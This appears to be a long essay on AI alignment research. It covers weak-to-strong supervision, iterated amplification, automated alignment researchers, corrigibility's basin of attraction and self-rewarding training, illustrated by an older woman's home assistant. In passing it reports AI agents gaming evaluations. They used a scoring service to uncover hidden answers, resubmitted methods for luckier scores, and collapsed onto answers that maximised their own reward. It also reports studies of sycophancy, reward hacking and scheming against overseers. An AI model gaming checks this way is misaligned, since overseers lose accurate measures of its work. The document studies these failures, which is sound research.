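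In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the principles themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, and twelve leading models differed substantially in how they responded to over 70,000 of them. On the requests that caused the most disagreement, frequent violations of OpenAI's published rules by its own models were 5 to 13 times as common as usual. Some of these rules contradicted each other or did not settle the case. The researchers also had three models judge whether answers complied with the rules. The judges agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the same wording differently.

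This puts Steiner's idea to practical use, since disagreement between models shows where a written account of values needs work. But the test can't find mistakes that the models share. In Machidon and colleagues' toll-booth case, the models all gave the same reason and most people gave another, so a developer who looked only for disagreement between models would have found nothing to correct.

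## Handing the search to a more capable system

Suppose the woman's assistant has spent two years learning what she values, and a much more capable one is about to replace it. The new assistant can read a forty-page tenancy agreement in seconds and compare hundreds of flats, but it has never worked with her. She and the old assistant have to train a system whose work neither of them can fully check.

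In such a handover, researchers call the less capable system the weak supervisor and the more capable one the strong student. The old assistant could label a thousand past offers by whether she would welcome or refuse them, and the new one could learn from the labels. Some labels will be wrong, and the effect of these errors depends on whether they follow a pattern.

Suppose she likes all morning visits, but the old assistant carelessly mislabels one in ten. A student that learns the overall pattern will predict that she likes morning visits and be right every time, even though its supervisor was right only nine times in ten. But suppose the old assistant also recorded every evening refusal as a real dislike, when she was only tired. Because these errors follow a pattern, the student will probably copy them, and more labels of the same kind will make it more confident in them.

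A more capable assistant can also make an inherited error worse. If the old assistant decided after one awkward afternoon that its user dislikes visitors from her church, the new one may identify the vicar, the choir and the neighbour who drives her there as part of that group, and turn them all away. The old assistant should therefore hand over its observations as well as its conclusions. A note that she refused a visit at eight in the evening but accepted the same visit the next morning gives the new assistant a chance to notice that she was tired.

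### Assistants that help to judge their successors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a procedure called approval-directed bootstrapping. An approval-directed system takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. In Christiano's description, a system called Arthur predicts how a person called Hugh would rate each possible action. Sometimes Hugh actually rates the actions, and his ratings train the model that makes these predictions.

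This approach works best when the overseer, Hugh, is very intelligent. To help with this, he can consult another copy of Arthur before he answers. As Arthur improves, Hugh gets better advice and gives better ratings, and Arthur can learn more from them. The hope is that a weak overseer that thinks for a long time can supervise a system slightly more intelligent than itself, and that this system can then help supervise the next one.

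Suppose the new assistant proposes that the woman move to a sheltered flat. She asks the old assistant to go through the agreement, and it points out a clause that lets staff come in without knocking, so she gives the proposal a very low rating. She would have missed the clause on her own, and the old assistant might not have known how much she would mind it. But if the old assistant thinks that only safety matters to her, it may not mention the clause. She will then approve the flat, and the new assistant will wrongly learn that she doesn't mind staff walking in.

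Iterated amplification builds up the supervision from small tasks instead. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the procedure as follows:

1. People demonstrate very small tasks, and a system learns to do them.
2. People take slightly larger tasks and break them into pieces. The system solves the pieces, and people put the answers together.
3. The system trains on these assembled answers until it can do the larger tasks without human help.
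4. The process repeats with tasks that are larger again.

The training in step 3 saves a lot of work. Suppose every task splits into three parts and there are five levels of splitting. Solving one large task from scratch would mean solving 243 of the smallest tasks and combining the answers. If the system has already learned to solve tasks one level down, a person only has to split the large task once and combine three answers.

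Errors can build up over the same levels. Suppose the large answer is right only if all 243 small answers are. If each small answer independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the large answer will be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Training at each level may remove careless mistakes, so the real figure could be much higher. But it would not remove a mistake that people make every time they split up a task, such as failing to ask whether a flat has room for the woman's piano.

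The method assumes that people can do the smallest tasks and can see how a larger one divides. OpenAI tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph. It did about as well as ordinary training on the correct answers, even though it never saw those answers. In these tests, a simple algorithm took the place of the human, and the rule for combining the pieces was known to be right. Nobody has a rule like that for choosing a home. The woman may like the rent, the layout and the street and still not want to live there.

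In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a variant called recursive reward modelling. People train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. They then use these assistants to help evaluate the results of a harder task, and use the assisted judgements to train a reward model (a learned scoring function) for the next system. A person still makes each judgement with a model's help, unlike in AI feedback from written principles, where a model makes the individual judgements. The new system can find solutions that nobody demonstrated, but it optimises a learned score, so Goodhart's law applies.

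Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that such procedures work for the hardest judgements. Their argument concerns AI safety research, but it also applies to the flat. Splitting up a hard question is useful only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and it often leaves parts that still need judgement, about which experts may disagree. Existing procedures also have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

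Suppose four helpers each check the plan to move, and each would miss a serious problem one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it once in 10,000 cases. But if they all rely on the same file about the woman, all four will miss any problem that isn't in the file. The chance that they all miss a serious problem could then be as high as one in ten, but she would still see four separate approvals.

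### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study such handovers before anyone had a superhuman system. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one as the student. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

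They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, and called its accuracy the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

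If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the PGR is $12/20 = 0.6$. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

Burns and colleagues had reason to expect more than 0, because a large model trained on a lot of text may already have a good idea of, say, whether an answer is honest. The supervisor then only has to show it which idea to use. *Alignment By Default* suggests something similar about human values.

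The experiments covered 22 language tasks, including some about ethics, chess puzzles, and the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In the chained version, the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labelled examples for a second, larger model, which in turn labelled examples for the final student.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped | Effect of chaining |
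|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers | Small gain |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases where the models were close in size | Chaining | Clear gain, especially for large students |
| Chat preferences | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without their ratings, which added 10 to 20 points | None |

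Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but they recovered the least performance on the preference task, which was the closest to learning what people value. Chaining several short steps helped in chess because students there did well when the gap between them and their supervisors was small and badly when it was large. The preference task had no such pattern, so chaining didn't help there.

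The confidence method, which trains the student to favour its own predictions even when they contradict the labels, gave the most striking result. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Favouring the student's predictions is sensible when the labels contain factual mistakes. But a label that contradicts the student's prediction about what someone wants could be either a mistake or a correct record of an unusual preference. If the old assistant reports that the woman would rather risk a fall than have a stranger help her wash, a confident student may "correct" this to the common view. Training models repeatedly on their own judgements carries a similar risk.

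Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic:

- Future systems will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may find it easy to copy human errors. The large models in the experiments had no special training in imitating small ones, and larger students actually copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.
- The students had probably read human answers to similar questions during their original training. A superhuman system's best knowledge might not appear in anything people have written, which could make it harder to draw out.

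The second worry has a partial answer. An old image classifier successfully supervised a stronger vision model that had never seen labels, so the method can draw out knowledge that a model acquired without them. The worry may also matter less for common human values than for one woman's values, most of which nobody has written about.

### Newer results on preferences

Later theoretical work examines when a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that without pre-training, the strong model fails to learn because noise overwhelms the useful signal. Pre-training gives it a starting point from which it can overcome the supervisor's bias. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be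 accurate and suitably confident, and the strong model must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

When the student disagrees with its supervisor, one of them may be wrong, or both. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, prove a more cautious result. If $R_w$ is the supervisor's average squared error and $M$ is the average squared difference between the two models' scores, then the student's error $R_s$ satisfies

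$$R_s \le \left(\sqrt{R_w} + \sqrt{M}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the supervisor's error $R_w$ is 0.04 and its disagreement with the student $M$ is 0.01. If the favourable result holds for squared error, the student's error is at most 0.03. Under the cautious result, it could be as high as 0.09, more than twice the supervisor's. The student could therefore be correcting its supervisor's errors or adding to them, with the same amount of disagreement in both cases.

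A student may also learn patterns specific to one collection of answers. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students on one set of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other sets that covered the same trait. The sets differed in prompts, style and instructions to raters. One student trained on preferences about harmlessness beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the original set but by only 0.52 on another. Some students did worse than their supervisors on the new set.

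The study also shows how misleading PGR can be. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5 per cent on its own set and still transferred badly to another. Figures like this can arise when the supervisor and the ceiling model are almost equally accurate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the supervisor scores 80 per cent and the ceiling model scores 80.1 per cent, a student that scores 81 per cent has a PGR of 1,000 per cent after gaining only one point.

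Le and colleagues' remedy penalises a student if its internal representations move too far from those it had before training on the supervisor's labels. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one of its students still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new set of data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and lets the student learn how much to trust each. It reports a 33 per cent improvement over the best alternative on a preference task. For the woman, the supervisors might be her old assistant, her sister and her daughter. But if the daughter disagrees with the others about the flat, she may be accurately describing her own wishes, and learning how much to trust each supervisor does not determine whose wishes should count.

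### Automated alignment researchers

A more capable system could also take over the search for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study that Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

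This looks like a solution to the task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst, but there are reasons for caution. The models were small, and the correct answers were the ratings in existing datasets. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used tricks the researchers had not predicted, such as trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or using the scoring service to work out a few of the hidden answers.

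The best method also transferred to mathematics and coding, while another worked for mathematics but failed for code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a much larger production model, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

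Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced named safety failures such as sycophancy. Later that year, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader task. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and hallucination. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

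Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For a benchmark with a top score of 1, the agents' success was

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 0.33 but its geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following.

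The top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also nearly always did better in Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which supports using several.

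For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

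In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5's roughly 2,400 examples raised that model's score on the Petri audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But the early version had already had some alignment training, the two models were close in general ability, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that was used for the final score.

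Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cases. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks.

### Repairing a known failure and finding out what people value

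*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper refers more cautiously to benchmarks specified in advance. Fallible people still decided what the benchmarks count as a failure, and that decision depends on values. The table gives three of the study's definitions and a question that each leaves open in the woman's home.

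| Failure | What the study counts as a failure | What the assistant still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth | When she says she doesn't need a rail, is she wrong about the risk or willing to take it? |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | May it tell her daughter about a stumble? |
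| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a gratuitous advantage | Which of her affairs may it run while she is in hospital? |

A thousand automated researchers could make the assistant better at keeping secrets without finding out whether its user wants a particular secret kept. If the benchmark counts any message to a relative as a violation, and the user wants her daughter told, better scores would make the assistant serve her worse. Chen and colleagues make the related point that their agents have nothing to improve when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark.

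The weak-to-strong experiments have the same limit. A PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences means a student predicted the raters' choices almost as well as the ceiling model, which was trained directly on such choices. If the raters were careless or overlooked something, the ceiling model learned their mistakes too.

Bowkis and colleagues would not hand over tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. They think AI agents' mistakes on such tasks will be harder to spot than human ones, even if the agents mean no harm. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make errors that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for secret scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. In most fields, later experience exposes such errors, but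 with a sufficiently powerful system, that experience could be a catastrophe.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about what the easier research could contribute. He argues that agents could do a huge amount of experimental work on ways of evaluating AI systems, and that people could then use these methods to judge harder research. He adds that the analysis changes if agents might be scheming against their overseers. The central question is whether a method's success on tasks people can check is good reason to trust it on tasks they can't.

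We can check one person's values in a limited way. The woman is the expert on many questions about her own life, so she could answer fifty new ones and withhold her answers from both assistants. An automated researcher could then look for methods of asking questions and drawing inferences that predict those answers better, as long as its number of guesses is limited. This would be real progress in finding out what she values, but only on questions that she can already answer and that somebody thought to ask.

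### Signs of a bad handover

A student that reproduces its supervisor's mistakes can be easy to detect. Suppose the woman goes through 100 yes-or-no decisions and finds that the old assistant was right about 70 of them. If the new assistant agrees with the old one on 90, it must have repeated at least 20 of the 30 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that, in many cases, students with simple training agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

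Scoring the student against the supervisor's labels can't reveal the problem, because a student that copies them perfectly gets a perfect score. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen all the training data once. If the new assistant gets steadily better at predicting the old one's notes while the woman corrects it more often, it has been trained for too long.

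Sudden confidence is another warning. Osooli and colleagues counted how many of the student's errors were confident ones about something that had left the supervisor unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although a student can make such errors without intending to deceive. Of the quantities they measured, the variance of the student's own scores was most strongly associated with these errors. In the woman's home, the old assistant may have noted that it didn't know whether she would want the vicar told about a hospital stay. If the new assistant is certain and can't point to anything she has said or done since, she should ask where the certainty came from.

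It is also a bad sign if the new assistant does better only where someone can check the answers. It may pay every bill on time, find a cheaper pharmacy and never miss an appointment, while the woman sees less of her friends and has stopped playing the piano. Nobody scored the assistant on her friendships or her music. She could ask her sister, who took no part in training either assistant, what has changed since she switched. If the old assistant is still available, she can also go back to it while they find out why.

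## Judging whether the approximations are getting better

Suppose the woman keeps the new assistant and corrects it whenever it gets her values wrong. It revises its account of them forty times in the first month and only twice in the sixth. The account may now be close to what she values, or she may have grown tired of correcting it, or she may have begun to want whatever it offers. Revisions would become less frequent in all three cases, so she needs another way to tell whether the account is improving.

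### Why a rough account might be good enough to start from

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano gives a reason to expect the approximations to improve. Most systems would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of an overseer's, the distortion will persist from one system to the next, and may grow. A corrigible system instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can have this preference before it knows the overseer's preferences well, because even approximate knowledge of someone's preferences includes knowing that they would like the approximation to get better.

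Suppose the old assistant believed that the woman cared only about safety, and she asked it to prepare its replacement. If it simply pursued safety, it would tell the replacement to do the same. If it was corrigible, it would work out that she wanted the replacement to know her better and hand over its records of the times she had turned down something safe. It could do this without knowing that she valued company.

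Christiano concludes that a neighbourhood of starting points leads to acceptable outcomes. He calls it a broad basin of attraction, because repeated correction leads to the same place from anywhere in it. On this view, a small mistake by an AI system designing its own successor isn't fatal, because the successor is still in the basin.

The argument relies on some knowledge being easy to get. A system doesn't need a detailed model of the woman to predict that she wants it to stop when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. Christiano expects more intelligent systems to make such predictions more easily. His claim is about systems that act on their overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct them. A system that accepts correction only because this serves long-term goals is much less safe, since a slight difference in goals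 can lead it to work against its overseer, and it may lose its reason to defer. Christiano also calls his account a simplification and grants that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations.

*The limits of corrigibility* disputes how much of this knowledge is easy to acquire, arguing that outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and that this matters more as a system's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. The off button is one of the simple cases. But suppose the assistant describes what a broken hip is like just before asking whether she wants a bath rail. Whether that informs or pressures her depends partly on what she considers fair, which the assistant knows only approximately.

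### When the person doing the correcting is mistaken

Wei Dai's reply, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), points out that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They may also be careless with new technology, such as messages an AI system has optimised for persuasion.

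Suppose the woman learned as a child that accepting help is shameful. She would drop this belief if she talked it through, but she refuses to discuss it. A corrigible assistant respects her refusal and gets better at arranging for her to live without help. It learns more about what she says she wants without getting closer to what she would want if she had thought about it.

Dai treats the overseer and the system as one agent that starts with a distorted version of the overseer's values. That agent can end up with the right values only if there is a basin of attraction around those values as well as around corrigibility. But if the values have such a basin, a system that tries to learn them directly could benefit from it too, so Christiano's argument gives less reason to prefer corrigible systems.

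One commenter answered that corrigibility mainly protects against locking in the wrong preferences, whereas a value learner might lock in its best guess. Dai thought that a corrigible system also had a very high risk of locking in mistakes, because it would follow an overseer with bad habits of thought. A value learner, in Dai's view, would at least have to form an account of those habits, and someone who inspected that account could become alarmed.

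In the same discussion, Abram Demski guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful enough, but that it is very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. He thinks it is harder to be mistaken about general principles of learning than about particular values, and that good principles can correct themselves, since people can observe which ones work. The assistant could easily recover from a wrong guess about how much gardening the woman wants. But if it wrongly decides that her complaints are only moods, it will ignore the evidence that would correct this mistake and many others.

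Demski's idea of being careful includes having each new system aim at what people would conclude after more thought. If each system only builds on its predecessor's best guess, the result is a random walk. Suppose there are 25 handovers, and each adds an independent error with a typical size of 1. If every assistant copies its predecessor's account, the typical error at the end is 5, because the typical total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. It stays at about 1 if every assistant learns from the woman again instead.

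Dai doubted that humanity would be so careful. He generously estimated that, in connection with AI risk, the equivalent of three people were working full-time on how people reason about philosophy or on their preferences about their own preferences.

### Whether value learning has to converge

Dearnaley is more confident. In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, he argues that the basin is moderately large because a system needs to know only four simple facts to be inside it: that fallible people built its goals and may have got them wrong, that they would want its goals to match theirs, that any mismatch is therefore a design fault that someone should repair, and that their wishes take priority over its own. He thinks designers would miss the basin only if they made a mistake as bad as leaving the wings off an aircraft.

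Dearnaley asked GPT-4 about these facts, and its answers suggested to him that the model was already inside. The answers show that GPT-4 could state the facts, but they don't show that it would act on them.

He later set out three requirements for convergence:

1. The system must be willing to change its goals, and must stay willing after each change.
2. The process that changes them must aim at what people want.
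3. The changes must add up to net progress, and none of them may take the system out of the basin along the way.

The first requirement is awkward because an account of someone's values is a poor standard for judging its own replacement. Suppose the assistant plans one week using its present account and another using a proposed new one. Under the present account, the first week scores 8 and the second 6. Under the new account, they score 5 and 9. Predictably, each plan scores higher under the account used to make it. Dearnaley concludes that consulting either account is useless, and that the system should look for evidence about which is closer to what people want. For the assistant, that might mean trying both weeks and seeing which one the woman complains about.

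Dearnaley acknowledges that a system must already be approximately aligned to meet the second requirement, because it has to care about what people want. He regards the third as a large research project that combines engineering with the sciences of human behaviour. Still, he argues that a value learner will converge unless its prior is badly wrong, because by design it starts with the aim of serving human values, accepts that it doesn't fully know what they are, and updates its beliefs on evidence.

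A prior can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose the assistant considers only two accounts of the woman: she is sociable and accepts 90 per cent of invitations, or she is private and accepts 20 per cent. She actually accepts 60 per cent. If she accepts 60 of the next 100, this record is about 1,170 times as likely on the sociable account as on the private one. An assistant that began by thinking the two equally likely is now 99.9 per cent confident that she is sociable. More evidence of the same kind will make the assistant more confident, but it will still accept far too many invitations for her.

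Evidence may be unable to distinguish two accounts of what a person values. Suppose an assistant is 80 per cent confident that a woman enjoys her neighbour's visits and gives a 20 per cent chance that she only puts up with them out of politeness. If both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, it will still be 80 per cent confident after ten years of watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some rival accounts always fit the behaviour equally well, so convergence also depends on the normative assumptions the system starts with.

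### Several places to end up

Even a learner with a good prior could settle on different estimates, because it affects the person it learns from. Suppose one assistant books three outings a week for the woman. The walking keeps her steady, and she still wants three. Suppose instead that another assistant starts with a lower estimate and books one. She becomes stiff and nervous, and within a year she wants none. Each assistant ends up with an accurate account of what she wants, but what she wants depends on how many outings it booked.

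A commenter on Dai's essay described the same problem on a larger scale. Over several generations, an AI system shapes the society that people grow up in, and those people correct the system. Every step might look reasonable to the people living at the time, without the system deceiving anyone. The commenter thought it would be astonishing if such a process had only one stable outcome, and asked whether some outcomes might be terrible by our standards.

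Our disapproval wouldn't settle the matter, because people in the future may know things we don't. But they may also be addicts who contentedly stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains all day. To tell the two cases apart, the commenter suggested asking, only as a tie-breaker, whether the changed people could still survive as hunter-gatherers. The test would identify the addicts, but an older woman with an unreliable hip could also fail it, even if she was thinking very clearly about her own life.

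Another commenter defended Christiano's picture. Each system in a chain of corrigible systems refers back to the same overseers, so small changes in those people are unlikely to lead every system into the same mistake. The commenter thought things would go wrong only if the systems were also nudging people towards different preferences, which seemed very contrived. But a home assistant could easily do this without anybody intending it, because arranging someone's days changes her habits, her health and the people she meets.

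### A toy model of compounding errors

Dearnaley's third requirement and Demski's remark about carefulness both concern a race between the errors that each round of correction removes and the errors it introduces. A toy model shows how this can go. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these numbers. Let $e$ be the error in the current account, with 0 for a perfect one, and suppose that each round changes it to

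$$e' = 0.5e + e^2.$$

The first term means that correction halves the error. The second is the error added by using a faulty account to interpret the corrections. It is small when the account is nearly right and grows quickly as the account gets less accurate.

An account's error stays the same from one round to the next if $0.5e + e^2 = e$, which happens at 0 and at 0.5. The error converges to zero if it starts below 0.5 and keeps growing if it starts above 0.5. The basin of attraction is therefore all starting errors below 0.5, which makes this a simple example of Christiano's claim.

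Now suppose that each round also adds 0.04 of fresh error, because the assistant mishears something or the woman's circumstances change. The error then stays the same when

$$e^2 - 0.5e + 0.04 = 0,$$

which gives 0.1 and 0.4. The process no longer reaches zero. It settles at 0.1, and only from starts below 0.4. If the fresh error is more than 0.0625, the equation has no solution, and the account eventually gets worse wherever it starts.

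| Round | Start 0.45, no fresh error | Start 0.35, fresh error 0.04 | Start 0.45, fresh error 0.04 | Start 0.10, fresh error 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 24 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | far larger | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | far larger | 0.97 |

The last column is the most worrying because its error would look nearly settled to anyone watching before it grows rapidly. The column starts with the best account of the four, and its error changes by less than 0.01 a round from the seventh round to the eighteenth. The rapid growth comes after the error passes 0.5 in the twenty-seventh round.

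Reducing the fresh error from 0.04 to 0.02 lowers the remaining error from 0.1 to about 0.04 and widens the basin from 0.4 to about 0.46. The model can also represent Demski's thin directions. If a mistake about how to treat the woman's complaints does ten times as much damage to later corrections, the second term becomes $10e^2$, and without fresh error the process converges only if the starting error is below 0.05.

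In the model we can see the error, but the woman sees only how much the account changes from month to month. An account that has settled at an error of 0.1 changes no more than one that has settled at 0.

### Models trained on their own judgements

Researchers have trained language models repeatedly on the models' own judgements, which provides some evidence about this kind of process. A well-known early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest.

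The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, was 9.94 per cent after training on the human examples. It rose to 15.38 per cent after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44 per cent after two. The model also became a better judge, as its scores agreed more closely with human rankings that Yuan and colleagues had kept out of training. This looks like bootstrapping, but the experiment ran for only two rounds, and the model showed no gain in mathematics or logical reasoning. The researchers suspected that it was making better use of what it already knew, and they expected the effect to level off.

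Later work found that such gains can reverse. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that under ordinary self-rewarding, a small Llama model's win rate on one benchmark, corrected for answer length, rose from 2.99 to 3.93 per cent in the first round and then fell to 2.74 per cent, below where it had started. On a second benchmark the model stayed above its starting score, so whether it got worse depends partly on the benchmark.

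*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a clearer failure. The researchers rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. Its accuracy improved for a while. Then its reward suddenly jumped, and at about the same time its accuracy on questions kept out of training collapsed. It had apparently learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not that answer was correct. Someone who watched only the reward would have thought the model was doing better than ever.

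*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes such collapses to a "self-consistent illusion", in which the model being trained produces its own reward from a single view of each problem. Its remedies are to check answers against a second view of the problem and to separate the reward from the current version of the model. Both go a small way towards getting an independent judgment, and both made training more stable.

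*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with these methods, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, after which performance levels off. In this analysis, a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer, and "failure" means that it gives too low a probability to its own most likely answer. Fu and colleagues say explicitly that the early rounds make the model more consistent with itself rather than fitting it to anyone's real preferences.

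We can see what this implies from their update rule. If $\pi_t(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in round $t$, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is positive and sets the size of the step. Raising every probability to the same power never changes which answer is the most likely, so the model grows more confident in whatever it favoured at the start. With two possible answers and $\beta = 1$, this is the same rule as for the assistant that counted its own interpretations as fresh evidence. The theorem requires much smaller steps, but they go in the same direction. A bad start stops mattering to how confident the model is, and in the ideal case it never stops mattering to which answer the model is confident in.

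### Which faults grow and which fade

Models trained on their own output don't always drift. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth round or later.

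When the models learned from documents, the traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In the rest, they mostly faded or stayed the same. The rare increases were also fragile. In one chat experiment, optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but it almost vanished with 26. Most of the models whose traits grew also became less coherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

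Training on preferences gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, as might happen if users always liked the latest version best. When each round continued from the previous model, traits reliably grew stronger, often without much loss of coherence. Restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped this growth. The comparison supports Demski's advice against building each system on the last one's best guess, although the researchers had planted the traits themselves, in fairly small models. In other runs, traits persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing or fading, so a process like this could be stable even if it were preserving a mistake.

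*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines which faults survive when a model is trained to agree with itself. Africa and Mani trained 108 models to have particular faults, then applied seven consistency training methods, including self-rewarding and having the model revise its own drafts. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task, generally decreased, and two of the methods reduced it in 80 per cent of runs. Broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training on bad advice usually decreased too. But sycophancy usually got worse, decreasing in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

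Africa and Mani suggest that pressure towards consistency removes brittle faults, which come and go with the wording of a question, and strengthens faults that are stable and coherent. They also prove that keeping only the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers have it more often, and less common if they have it less often. In practice, though, training the models on their own answers without any selection produced much of the reduction in brittle faults.

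Sycophancy is an especially bad fault to strengthen in a system that people are supposed to correct. The sycophantic models in this experiment had learned to confirm a user's wrong answer to a sum. An assistant with the same fault would agree with the woman when she said she was managing perfectly well, and would record her satisfaction as evidence that its account of her was right.

### Why settling down proves so little

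The assistant stops revising its account when it finds nothing more to correct, but this shows only that the account passes the assistant's own test. The test may miss some errors, as majority voting did for the reasoning models, or the woman may have changed to fit the account.

One could reply that her true values are whatever she would settle on after reflecting in the way she most endorses. A commenter on Dai's essay knew of no other way to locate true values, and thought the idea might be meaningless without such a basin. On this definition, settling is part of what makes an account of her values right, but only if it results from the kind of reflection she most endorses. An account that stopped changing because she was tired of being asked doesn't qualify, and someone still has to find out how she would want to reflect.

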